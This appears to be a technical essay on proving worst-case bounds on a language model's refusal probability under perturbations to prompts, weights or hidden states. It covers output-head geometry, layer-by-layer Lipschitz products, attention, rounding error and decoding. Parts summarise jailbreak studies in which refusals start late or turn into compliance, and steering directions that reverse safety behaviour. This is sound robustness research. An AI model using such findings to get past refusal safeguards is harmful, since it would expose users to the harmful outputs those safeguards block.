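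Models without a cap also have a minimum refusal probability. In the worked example, the hidden state has length 64 and no two of the rows that matter are more than 1.5 apart, so without offsets no other token's logit can exceed the refusal token's by more than 1.5 × 64 = 96 nats. With 128,256 tokens, the refusal probability is therefore at least about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ for every prompt. This minimum is far higher than the 10⁻⁹⁶ from the spectral bound, even though that bound starts from a state where the model refuses with probability 0.99.

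### Why a local slope is not a certificate

When P_R = 0.99 and B = 5, the guaranteed minimum of P_R is 0.40. Multiplying the initial slope, 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 per nat, by B gives a drop of only 0.05, to 0.94. This underestimates the possible drop because σ is nearly flat close to 1 and 25 times as steep at P_R = 0.5, so a certificate has to account for the slope along the whole path.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a radius that uses only the slope at the starting point. They call it the Token Constraint Bound:

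δ_TCB = ε / √( Σ_i p_i² ‖w_i − μ_w‖² )

Here μ_w is the average of the head's rows, weighted by the current token probabilities. The square root measures how sensitive all the probabilities are to a very small change in h. The user chooses ε, the largest acceptable length of the change in the probability vector. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 in their experiments, which is too large to guarantee that the top token stays the same. For example, if two tokens go from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the top token changes even though the vector moves only 0.99.

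Across 309 varied prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, δ_TCB had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary and −0.40 with the logit margin. The effective vocabulary, 1/Σ p_i², is roughly the number of tokens that share the probability, and the logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits. On these prompts, δ_TCB tended to be larger when the model was less certain, because every p_i² is small when many tokens share the probability. Across 360 prompts modified to make the model confident, the correlation was 0.08 with the effective vocabulary and 0.62 with the margin. A large δ_TCB can therefore mean either that the model is very sure or that it is very unsure.

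Liu and colleagues describe δ_TCB as a guarantee to a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the slope at h as constant. This fails badly for confident predictions. As the top token's probability approaches 1, every term in the sum goes to zero and δ_TCB grows without limit. But the distance to a different prediction stays finite. If k is the top token, the shortest shift that makes another token tie with it has length

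min_j (z_k − z_j) / ‖w_k − w_j‖

Each fraction is the distance from h to the flat boundary where tokens j and k have equal logits. The formula is exact if Δh can be any vector, and it is a lower bound if h must stay on its sphere.

With two tokens whose rows are a distance D apart, a margin of m nats gives a true distance of m/D, while δ_TCB is close to e^m/(√2 D) when m is large, so δ_TCB grows exponentially with the margin and the true distance grows only linearly. For one prompt based on a school maths problem, Liu and colleagues report a margin of 11.29 and a δ_TCB of 49,450. If the second most likely token held nearly all of the remaining probability, its row was about 1.14 from the top token's row, and a shift of 9.9 would have been enough to change the prediction. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4096, so two of its final hidden states could be 49,450 apart only if the largest final gain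 exceeded 386.

δ_TCB may still be useful for comparing prompts. When Liu and colleagues tuned prompts for both accuracy and δ_TCB, worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt was 65%. It was 40% when they selected prompts by the probability of the correct answer alone.

Linear estimates also become inaccurate when a change enters at a middle layer. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this on eight language models with up to 3 billion parameters. It estimates how far a hidden state can move along a direction before the curvature of the model's response becomes large relative to the slope. At a standard steering strength, the response was no longer proportional to the push for 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. Attribution patching, which predicts the effect of an intervention from the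 gradient alone, captured only 23% to 47% of the real effect. The post's estimated distance isn't a guaranteed bound either, because it ignores all terms beyond the third order.

As with quantisation errors, the direction of a change can matter more than its size. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) calculated the directions in which the effect of a steering vector curves most, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These directions accounted for only 1–5% of a standard steering vector's squared length, but steering along them reversed the intended behaviour in 53–100% of cases across all 36 conditions tested. A bound based on D_R covers every direction at the output head, including any like these.

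### From the first token to the whole response

Small changes at each token can add up over a long response. To bound their total effect, we first need to bound how much the distribution of a single token can change. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this change with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all token probabilities. Total variation equals the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens.

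For any such set, the log-odds interval limits the change in probability to σ(ℓ) − σ(ℓ − B), or the same expression with the signs reversed. The change is largest when the interval is centred on zero, which gives

τ = σ(B/2) − σ(−B/2) = tanh(B/4)

This is close to B/4 for small B, but it never exceeds 1.

B now has to bound the gap between any two tokens, including two outside the refusal set, so we replace D_R with D, the largest distance between any two rows of the head. We can avoid comparing every pair by using twice the largest distance from a row to the mean row, which is an upper bound on D.

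Suppose the original model and the changed model write a response side by side, using shared random numbers. As long as they have written the same text so far, we can arrange the random numbers so that they choose the same next token with probability at least 1 − τ. After T tokens, the two responses are identical with probability at least (1 − τ)^T. The probability of any property of the response, such as refusing throughout, can therefore change by at most

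1 − (1 − tanh(B/4))^T

With B = 0.1, this bound is 0.64 at 40 tokens and 0.99 at 200. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a simpler bound, the sum of the expected changes at each step. If every step changes by the full τ, the sum is 1.0 at 40 tokens and 5.0 at 200. The sum can be the smaller bound if the change is much smaller than τ on most of the text the original model writes.

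We can also bound the change in ℓ_E, the log-odds of the event E that the whole response is a refusal. Suppose that, whatever the next token is, changes at later steps lower the log-odds of E by at most c. Averaging the probability of E over the original next-token probabilities preserves this bound, because σ(ℓ − c) is a convex function of σ(ℓ). Changing the next-token probabilities then lowers the log-odds by at most another B. If we work backwards from the last token, each of the T steps adds at most B to the bound, so ℓ_E falls by at most TB.

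The table below applies both methods to a response that originally refuses with probability 0.99, with B = 0.1.

| Tokens (T) | Largest possible change | Minimum from subtracting this change | Minimum from response log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.0045 |
| 200 | 0.99 | below 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Both minimums are valid, so we can use the higher one. Neither is useful at 200 tokens, even though B = 0.1 corresponds to moving the hidden state by only 0.1% of its length when D = 1.5 and d = 4096. To keep the largest possible change over 200 tokens below 0.1, B has to be about 0.002 or less.

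These bounds also require the limit on Δh to hold at every position and for every text the model might have written so far, so checking a few sample responses isn't enough. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same accumulation during training, where small changes to individual tokens can add up and take the text far from what the original model would have written. It proposes limiting the average change over each opening stretch of the response, which controls the drift during training but doesn't certify the finished model.

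### Jumps under greedy decoding

The bounds above assume that the model samples each token according to its probability. Sampling at a temperature t first divides every logit by t, so B becomes B/t. At t = 0.1, a B of 0.1 becomes 1. As t approaches zero, B/t grows without limit and the bound on each step approaches 1.

Greedy decoding is the limiting case, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose "I" has a logit of 5.00, "Sure" has a logit of 4.99, and every other token has negligible probability. Lowering the first logit by 0.02 changes P_R from 0.5025 to 0.4975. Under greedy decoding, the same change switches the first token from "I" to "Sure", which can change the rest of the response.

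A lower bound of one half on P_R doesn't guarantee a refusal under greedy decoding. If two refusal tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 and "Sure" has 0.45, P_R is 0.55 but the model picks "Sure".

Greedy decoding needs a guarantee based on margins. If the top logit leads every other logit by more than B at each step of the original response, the changed model writes exactly the same response. Checking this takes only one run of the original model, because greedy decoding produces only one response. But the guarantee no longer holds if the lead is B or less at any step, even if the top two tokens are synonyms and both lead to a refusal.

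### Refusals that turn into compliance

A response can open with a refusal and then comply, so a lower bound on P_R doesn't by itself limit the probability of a harmful response. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked how the balance between refusal and compliance changes during a response. At each step, they subtracted the average logit of a set of refusal tokens from that of a set of compliance tokens. They did this for 720 greedy responses from four models to harmful requests that each used some form of jailbreak.

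They point out that successful jailbreaks can trigger no sign of refusal, trigger it too late, or trigger it only briefly. In one successful attack on Mistral, the refusal tokens first moved ahead at the 42nd token. Conversely, in 40.0% of the failed attacks, compliance was ahead before the first token but refusal was ahead on average over the response, compared with 7.7% of the successful attacks.

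The first few tokens are still informative. Park and colleagues found that the average balance over the first five tokens separated successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.771. If we pick one successful and one failed attack at random, the successful one has the balance further towards compliance about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A guarantee for the whole response therefore also needs s, the smallest probability, over all opening tokens in the refusal set, that the response keeps refusing. The probability of a full refusal is at least P_R × s. Both factors can fall when the model changes, so both need a lower bound. Suppose P_R and s both start at 0.99, B is 0.1, and the response has 40 tokens. The lower bound on P_R still rounds to 0.99, but the other 39 tokens reduce the lower bound on s to 0.67, so the probability of a full refusal is only guaranteed to be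 at least 0.66. Methods that explore the possible replies directly can bound this probability for a fixed prompt without using norms.

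## Carrying the bound back through the whole network

To use the head bounds, we need to know ‖Δh‖, the distance the final hidden state moves. When the prompt or an early layer's weights change, we have to bound that distance by following the change through every later layer and assuming that each layer amplifies it as much as it can.

If f has Lipschitz bound K_f and g has Lipschitz bound K_g, then applying f followed by g has bound K_g × K_f, and adding their outputs has bound K_f + K_g. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves both rules before turning to the parts of a standard transformer. To bound the whole network with these rules, we still need a Lipschitz constant for each part.

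### A constant for each part

The constant for a matrix multiplication is again the spectral norm, and adding a fixed bias vector doesn't change it. An activation function acts on each number separately, so its constant is the steepest slope of its curve. Luo and colleagues give 1 for ReLU, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU.

These values have to be rounded up. *LAWS* (2026), which proposes a self-certifying cache for neural networks, puts GELU's constant at about 1.1. The true maximum is 1.129, so a bound computed with 1.1 could be too low by 2.6% per layer, or by a factor of 2.3 over 32 layers.

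Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use a gated feed-forward step, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

W_down (swish(W_gate u) ⊙ W_up u)

Both factors can grow in proportion to the length of u, so their product can grow with the square of that length, and no single constant covers all inputs. If u has length at most R, the constant is at most 2.1 × R × ‖W_gate‖₂ ‖W_up‖₂ ‖W_down‖₂. The 2.1 is the sum of 1.1 for a change in the Swish factor and 1 for a change in the other factor. With R = 64, the length limit for d = 4096, the bound is about 134 even if all three matrices have a norm of 1.

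Normalisation can shrink or amplify a change. With the gain folded into the next matrix, RMSNorm amplifies small changes to x by a factor of at most

1 / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

A change to x shrinks at least tenfold if the entries of x have a root mean square of 10, but it can grow almost a hundredfold if the root mean square is 0.01. The constant ε limits the factor to 1/√ε, or 316 when ε is 10⁻⁵. For LayerNorm, the variance of the entries replaces ‖x‖²/d. A certificate has to use the smallest value of ‖x‖²/d, or of the variance, in the perturbation set. For RMSNorm this is easy to find, because every vector within distance r of x has length at least ‖x‖ − r.

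### Multiplying over the layers

In a standard chat model, the two sub-layers of each layer, attention and the feed-forward step, each read a normalised copy of the running vector x and add their output to it. If L is the bound for the normalisation and sub-layer together, the addition rule gives 1 + L for the whole step. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these steps, so

‖Δx_final‖ ≤ (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) … (1 + L₆₄) ‖Δx₀‖

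where x₀ is the vector that enters the first layer. If every L is 1, meaning that no sub-layer's output moves further than its input, the product is 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Luo and colleagues prove a more general bound that shows where this number comes from. It sums over all paths from input to output, and each path contributes the product of the constants along it. Here a path either passes through or skips each sub-layer, so there are 2⁶⁴ paths, and each contributes 1. The network could reach this total only if the changes along all the paths pointed in the same direction.

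In the earlier example with P_R = 0.99 and D_R = 1.5, refusal stayed more likely than not as long as the final hidden state moved by less than 3.1. If the final normalisation has a factor of 1, the certified radius at the first layer is 3.1 divided by the product. For L = 0.1, the product is 446 and the radius is 0.007. For L = 1, the radius is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹, and for L = 10, the product is about 4 × 10⁶⁶.

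The formula has to match the model's residual connections, which add each step's output back into x. *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) gives a complete bound for a language model. It multiplies the constants of the normalisation, attention and feed-forward step, adds 1, raises the result to the number of blocks, and multiplies by ‖W‖₂. This is correct for the paper's block, which has one residual connection around attention and the feed-forward step together. Standard models have two per block. If all the constants are 1, the single-connection formula gives 2³² for 32 layers, while two connections per block give 2⁶⁴, which is about four billion times larger. The single-connection formula would therefore not be a valid proof for a standard model.

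All the constants must also use the same norm. A prompt with n tokens enters the network as n vectors, and the total change can be measured as the sum of the distances the vectors move, the square root of the sum of the squared distances (the Frobenius norm), or the largest distance. If all n vectors move equally far, the Frobenius norm is √n times the largest distance, and the sum is n times the largest distance. Constants for different norms can't be multiplied together without these conversion factors.

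A change to the weights needs one more quantity. Let δ_t be the most that the new weights can change the output of sub-layer t for any normalised input. The final running vector then moves by at most

Σ_t δ_t × (1 + L_{t+1}) … (1 + L₆₄)

Changes in early layers have the largest multipliers because they pass through the most sub-layers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a product bound of this kind can hold for inputs of every length at once. The proof requires ε > 0, because otherwise the normalisation could amplify a change without limit.

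### Why attention has no global constant

In attention, each position computes a score for every position it can attend to. The score is the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values.

Suppose that each position holds a single number and that the query, key and value all equal that number. Three positions hold 0, R and −R. At the first position all scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. Now let R = 10 and raise the first number from 0 to 0.1. The scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and the output rises to 5.8, which is 58 times the change in the input. The slope of the output at 0 is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. The slope grows without limit as R increases, so no single constant bounds it for every R.

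Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant when its input vectors can have arbitrarily large norms. Attention does have one when its inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction matters little in practice, because there are only finitely many possible inputs. Normalisation also limits the norm of every vector that attention receives, whatever the prompt.

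Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit bound for this case. For one attention head, n positions and input vectors no longer than R, the Lipschitz constant in the Frobenius norm is at most

√3 ‖V‖₂ √( ‖A‖₂² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n )

Here V is the matrix that produces the values, and A combines the query and key matrices, so multiplying A by an input vector on each side gives a score. The bound grows as √n and applies to attention without a mask. Chat models use a mask so that no position can read later ones, and Castin and colleagues prove similar bounds for that case.

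Their estimates imply that ‖A‖₂R² is at least in the hundreds in pretrained GPT-2 and BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. If ‖A‖₂R² = 100 and ‖V‖₂ = 1, the bound for a single head on 1,000 tokens is about 11,000. The bound for all the heads in a layer is the sum of their individual bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

Castin and colleagues call the bound tight because they also prove a lower limit that grows as √n for any realistic prompt length. But the two limits match only in growth rate. In this example, with V equal to the identity matrix, the lower limit is about 32, roughly 1/350 of the upper limit.

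Castin and colleagues measured the slope of attention on ordinary text in BERT and GPT-2 and found that it grew only as n^(1/4). Making the text 16 times longer therefore doubled the slope, whereas √n growth would have quadrupled it. They could produce √n growth by constructing the vectors that enter attention, but real prompts may not produce such vectors.

### Training a model to have a small bound

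All these constants come from models that were not trained to keep the constants small. In the MIT thesis *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning*, Newhouse (2025) limits the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. The thesis's two versions of the 145-million-parameter transformer described earlier had bounds of 600 and 10²⁷⁴. Newhouse and others lowered these to 10 and 10²⁶⁴ in a July 2025 paper.

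The July paper measures the root mean square of each position's vector and takes the largest value over all positions. It changes the architecture so that bounds of 1 don't combine into a larger one. Each residual connection becomes a weighted average, (23/24)x + (1/24)f(x), whose bound is 1 if f has bound 1. Attention divides its scores by the width of the head instead of the square root of the width. The paper also removes the normalisation layers and scales GELU down to a maximum slope of 1.

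Without normalisation, nothing resets the length of the vectors that attention reads, so the calculation takes two passes. The first pass computes an upper limit on the size of the activations at every layer from the weight norms. The second pass computes the Lipschitz bound. If the bound before a residual connection is K, the bound after it is

(1 − α)K + αK × L_block, with α = 1/24

For a feed-forward block, L_block comes from the product of its two matrix norms. For an attention block, L_block also depends on the activation limits from the first pass, because the attention calculation has the constant max(1, ‖v‖ × max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)), where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values.

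| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its largest activation entry over a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, which the July paper suggests may mean the bound is loose. This may be because the bound allows for activations vastly larger than any that appeared. In the two-pass calculation, if every weight norm is 16, the limit on activation size passes 10²⁰ by the last layer, and the constant for attention grows with the square of that limit.

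Small bounds seem possible on easier tasks. A three-layer transformer trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2.

Two details affect how far to trust the bound of 10. The July paper's formula for the feed-forward block divides by 1.1289, GELU's maximum slope, even though the scaled GELU already accounts for that factor. Correcting this would raise the bound by about 6% when all norms are 1. The approximate method used to enforce the norm limit also left weight norms about 10% above it, so a certificate would have to use the norms of the final matrices instead of the intended limit.

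### How perturbations travel in trained models

Measured errors behave very differently from these products. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, a single-author preprint, Basu (2026) perturbed the embeddings of five language models and tracked the error from layer to layer. Basu reports the relative error, which is the length of the error divided by the length of the running vector.

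Relative error matters because the final normalisation removes the length of the running vector. With RMSNorm, a relative error r below 1 moves h by at most 2r√d/(2 − r). For d = 4096 and a relative error of 5%, this bound is 3.3.

Basu found that individual sub-layers, including their normalisation, could amplify a change by factors of roughly 300 to 13,000. If all 24 sub-layers of GPT-2 Small had a gain of 300, the product of the 1 + L factors would be about 3 × 10⁵⁹. But the relative error shrank at each of the 11 transitions between the model's layers.

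The error grew, but the running vector grew faster. In the first layer, the vector became about 11 times as long and the relative error halved, so the error became about 5.5 times as long. In larger models, the relative error sometimes grew too.

| Model | Transitions where relative error shrank | Largest factor for squared relative error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 11 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 23 | 2.05 |
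| LFM2-2.6B | 19 of 29 | 1.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 of 31 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 35 | 1.33 |

Even if every transition in Qwen3-8B had the largest factor measured in that model, the relative error would grow only about 150-fold from the first layer to the last. The product for its 36 layers, with L = 1 throughout, is 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹.

These measurements can't replace the product in a certificate, because Basu compared the models on 512 tokens with one size of perturbation and did not search for the most damaging direction. The preprint includes ten theorems that a proof-checking program verified, but their error bounds cover only single matrix multiplications. The theorems about shrinking errors assume growth factors that Basu measured.

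Errors that shrink from layer to layer also don't make a model robust to changes in its weights. When Basu compressed a single matrix in GPT-2 Small's first feed-forward step, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 23 to 459,927. Removing half of the weights with a crude method raised perplexity 120-fold in GPT-2 Small but only 11-fold in Mistral-7B, even though relative error grew at 14 of Mistral-7B's 31 layer transitions.

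### A limit on all reachable logits

*The Geometry of LLM Logits (an analytical outer bound)* (Ganapavarapu, 2025) bounds the length of the running vector without taking a product over layers. Every sub-layer reads a normalised vector, so its input has limited length, and therefore so does its output. The final running vector is the embedding plus all of these outputs, so its length is at most the sum of their maximum lengths. If each of 64 sub-layers can add a vector of length at most 64, together they add at most 4,096.

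Each of these limits confines a vector to a ball, which multiplying by W stretches into an ellipsoid in logit space. Every logit vector that a prompt can produce is a sum of one point from each ellipsoid. Ganapavarapu doesn't calculate the set of all such sums for a real model, and notes that the argument doesn't show that prompts can reach all of it.

The argument also applies W directly to the running vector. Llama, Qwen and Pythia models normalise it first, so the limit of 2√d on the distance between any two final hidden states still holds. For any change to the prompt or the earlier layers,

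‖Δh‖ ≤ min(K ‖Δx₀‖, 2√d)

where K is the product over the layers, including the final normalisation. For d = 4096 and K = 2⁶⁴, the second limit becomes the smaller of the two as soon as the input moves by more than 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. For any larger change, the layer-by-layer calculation adds nothing to the minimum of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ that already held for every prompt.

### Rounding errors

A change of 10⁻¹⁸ is too small for the model's arithmetic. Many models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, adding 10⁻¹⁸ to an entry near 1 leaves it unchanged. Each layer also introduces rounding errors many orders of magnitude larger than that change, and a certificate for the model as it runs has to cover them.

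Worst-case bounds on rounding errors grow exponentially with depth as well. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, prove a bound for a transformer with one attention head per layer. When all layers are identical, it grows per layer by the factor

1 + 4√d × s × c

Here s is the largest singular value of |W_k|ᵀ|W_q|, the product of the key and query matrices with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of W_kᵀW_q. With d = 4096 and s = c = 1, each layer multiplies the bound by 257, and 32 layers multiply it by about 10⁷⁷.

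The formula can't be applied directly to most chat models because they split attention into many narrow heads. For these heads, the smallest singular value of W_kᵀW_q is zero, which makes c infinite.

Budzinskiy and colleagues also simulated rounding in 5,000 random transformers with 40 layers and a width of 20. The mean relative error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower, so a few very large errors dominated the mean. The exponential growth is not purely an artefact of the proof, then, at least in small untrained networks. Larger norms of W_kᵀW_q were also associated with larger errors, and the researchers suggest computing the attention scores and softmax in higher precision.

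### The distance to the nearest other prompt

Norm bounds cover every vector near x₀, but a user who types text can only choose vectors from the embedding table. A certificate covers another prompt of the same length only if its radius is at least the smallest distance from any of the prompt's token embeddings to another embedding in the table. Swapping several tokens moves the input at least that far. Adding or deleting a token changes the number of vectors, so the result isn't in the ball around x₀.

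If the certified radius is smaller than that distance, the certificate covers only the original prompt, for which a single run already gives P_R. It covers none of the prompts that differ from the original in one token, and a 20-token prompt has about three million of these with the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the radius is large enough, the certificate could still cover rounding errors in the embeddings, or small vectors that someone with access to the model's internals adds to them.

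The test takes little compute, since a 1,000-token prompt needs only about 150 million distance calculations, but it is hard to pass. Suppose the nearest other embedding is at distance 1. Certifying a swap to that embedding in the example with P_R = 0.99 and D_R = 1.5 requires the product over all 64 sub-layers to be at most 3.1, so each L can be at most about 0.018.

The guarantee would also be weak for the transformer with a bound of 10. If two of its embeddings are perpendicular and each has a root mean square of 1, swapping one for the other changes the input by a root mean square of √2, so the bound lets the logits change by a root mean square of 14. Half of the logits could then rise by 14 and the other half fall by 14, which could change the gap between a refusal token and a compliant one by 28 nats. If the change were concentrated in a few logits, the gap could change by far more.

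## Telling a loose bound from a fragile model

A proven minimum refusal probability near zero has two possible causes. The proof may allow for changes in the log-odds that never occur, or a perturbation of the permitted size may actually stop the model from refusing. A better proof helps only in the first case. Both causes can be present at once, as in the two-token toy model with shifts of length 10. There, the proof allows the log-odds to fall three times as far as they can, but even the largest fall that can occur ends the refusal.

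A bound can be loose for several reasons, each with its own check. The quickest is to centre the output head, which removes the part of the spectral norm that comes from a shift common to all rows.

### Worst and typical directions

The spectral norm describes the one direction that a matrix stretches most. A random unit vector has, on average, only 1/d of its squared length along each of the d singular directions, so its root-mean-square stretch is

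‖W‖_F / √d

where ‖W‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, give both the worst-case and typical output movement for a small agent that follows commands such as "red north" on a plane. The agent's last step is a matrix that turns a hidden state of 64 numbers into two coordinates. The matrix has spectral norm 1.680 and Frobenius norm 1.767. If the hidden state moves by 0.5, the output can move by up to 0.840. For random directions, the root-mean-square output movement is 0.110, and the mean over 256 sampled directions was 0.095.

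The 0.840 bound is tight because the map is linear and a shift along its top singular direction produces exactly that movement. Whether 0.840 or 0.110 is relevant depends on the perturbation set. Someone who can choose the direction can reach 0.840. Random noise will usually stay near 0.110, but a guarantee based on that figure holds only with some probability. Real errors can fall in between. For example, Kaya found that 4-bit rounding errors affect safety behaviour differently from random errors of the same size.

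Random sampling is also a poor way to look for the worst case. For this agent, only about one random direction in 40,000 produces at least half of the maximum movement. In the worked example with d = 4096, the pair bound allowed a refusal gap to change by 4.8 nats, while the root-mean-square change over random directions is 4.8/64 = 0.075 nats. A shift along the difference between the two rows reaches the bound almost exactly, but a tester who tried a million random shifts would probably never see the gap change by more than 0.4 nats, and could wrongly conclude that the bound is 12 times too large.

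Miyashita's published singular values imply that the whole output head stretches its worst direction at least 12 times as much as a typical one in Gemma-2-2B, 9 times in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4 times in GPT-OSS-120B. The common shift may account for much of this, so the comparison is more informative on a centred head. Even then, as Xu notes, a squared singular value measures how widely the rows spread along a direction, counting every token equally. A direction can therefore rank high because it separates thousands of rare tokens that never compete with a refusal.

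D_R has a similar weakness. Suppose the logit for "I" is 10 nats above the runner-up's, and their rows are 1.0 apart. A rare token's row is 1.5 from the row for "I", which makes D_R 1.5, but its logit is 20 nats below that of "I". Dividing the smallest lead by D_R gives a radius of 10/1.5 = 6.7. Checking each token separately gives 10/1.0 = 10 for the runner-up and 20/1.5 = 13.3 for the rare token, so "I" remains the top token up to a radius of 10. Using D_R makes the radius a third smaller than the token-by-token check does, and that check needs only one pass over the vocabulary.

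### Layers that don't line up

Consider two layers with no activation function between them:

A = diag(10, 0.1) and B = diag(0.1, 10)

Layer A stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and layer B does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But applying A and then B leaves every vector unchanged, so the true norm of the two layers together is 1. For example, the vector (1, 0) becomes (10, 0) after A and (1, 0) again after B.

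*Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains why multiplying layers' Lipschitz constants generally gives a loose bound. Each layer's constant depends only on the direction that the layer expands most. Multiplying the constants assumes that each layer's most expanded output lines up exactly with the direction the next layer expands most.

Let u be the direction of the first matrix's most stretched output, and v the direction that the next matrix stretches most. An activation function between the layers can bring these two directions closer together. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much closer for matrices that stretch one direction far more than any other. An activation such as ReLU can multiply each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1. The worst pattern of slopes keeps the coordinates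 where u and v have the same sign and sets the rest to zero.

If u = v, the products u_i v_i add up to 1 and the activation layer doesn't lower the bound. If u and v are independent random directions in n dimensions, the products average about 2/(πn) in absolute value, and about half of them are positive. The positive ones add up to about 1/π, so each activation layer lowers the bound by a factor of about π. A plain network of 32 matrices has 31 activation layers between them, which together would lower the bound by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵.

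Luo and colleagues caution that the singular vectors of real layers are not independent, so checking requires adding up the positive products for the actual matrices. Transformers also gain less from misalignment than plain networks do, because residual connections carry the running vector past each sub-layer unchanged. If misalignment cut every L from 1 to 1/π, the product of the 64 factors 1 + L would fall from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ to about 5 × 10⁷. The certified radius at the first layer would rise from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, still far too small to cover a change of token.

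Small overestimates also compound. Setting each of the 64 factors 10% too high makes the product 446 times too large. Such compounding probably explains much of the gap between the bound of 10²⁶⁴ for one transformer and its actual activations, which never exceeded 160.

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole network from below and above. The steepest slope found at a finite sample of inputs gives the lower bound, and the product of the layer constants gives the upper bound. If the steepest sampled slope is 5 and the product is 10¹⁹, the true constant could be anywhere from 5 to 10¹⁹. A low sampled slope makes it plausible that the upper bound is loose but can't prove it, because the sample may have missed steeper regions.

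### Flat parts of the curve

The additive conversion uses softmax's steepest slope everywhere, but the slope at P_R = 0.99 is about 25 times smaller. If the log-odds can fall by at most 1 nat from there, the conversion bounds the drop in P_R at 0.25, while the true maximum drop is 0.017. Converting through the log-odds removes this looseness.

The same looseness can remain inside the network, where converting to log-odds doesn't remove it. Attention has its own softmax, and a head that puts 99% of its weight on one position responds only weakly to small changes in that position's score. A global constant must still allow for the steepest response. Comparing the slopes at the prompt in question with the constants in the bound shows whether this is happening.

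As with P_R, a flat slope at one point is not a certificate. The largest ratios Nair measured inside attention layers were close to the maximum of ½, so trained models also operate on the steep part of the curve.

### States that no prompt produces

A ball around the final hidden state contains every vector within a given distance, but a user who can only type text may be unable to reach most of them. The worst-case Δh in the proof may not correspond to any prompt.

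*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a result of this kind for steering. A model has only countably many possible prompts, so the hidden states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The squared distance between a steered state and the state from some other prompt is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a type that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The paper shows that it is not zero everywhere, so for weights drawn at random and then trained for a finite number of steps, the two states coincide with probability zero.

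The result also covers steering vectors computed as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the states would then differ at the next. Mishra and colleagues tried to recover a prompt from steered activations in three open-weight models and found no match. Prompts built from the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered activations or the steered replies.

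This rules out a prompt whose hidden state exactly matches the steered state, but not one that comes close. A prompt whose hidden state lies 0.001 from the steered state would have almost the same refusal probability. Adding a random vector of length 10⁻³⁰ to a hidden state would also make it impossible for any prompt to match exactly, with no noticeable effect on the output.

Counting gives a rough idea of how close prompts can come to an arbitrary point on the sphere of hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹⁰⁸ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Its hidden states have d = 4096 dimensions, so it would take more than 10⁵³⁰⁰ states to have one within 3.2 (5% of the radius) of every point on the sphere. Nearly all of the sphere is therefore further than 3.2 from any state that a prompt of up to 1,000 tokens can produce.

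This doesn't protect any particular refusal, because the reachable states could still cluster around it, and an attacker needs only one state where the refusal fails. A practical check is to run many prompts and record how far their final states spread along the worst direction. A wide spread shows that prompts can move the state that way. If the spread is narrow, that suggests the bound is loose, but only for the kinds of prompts tested.

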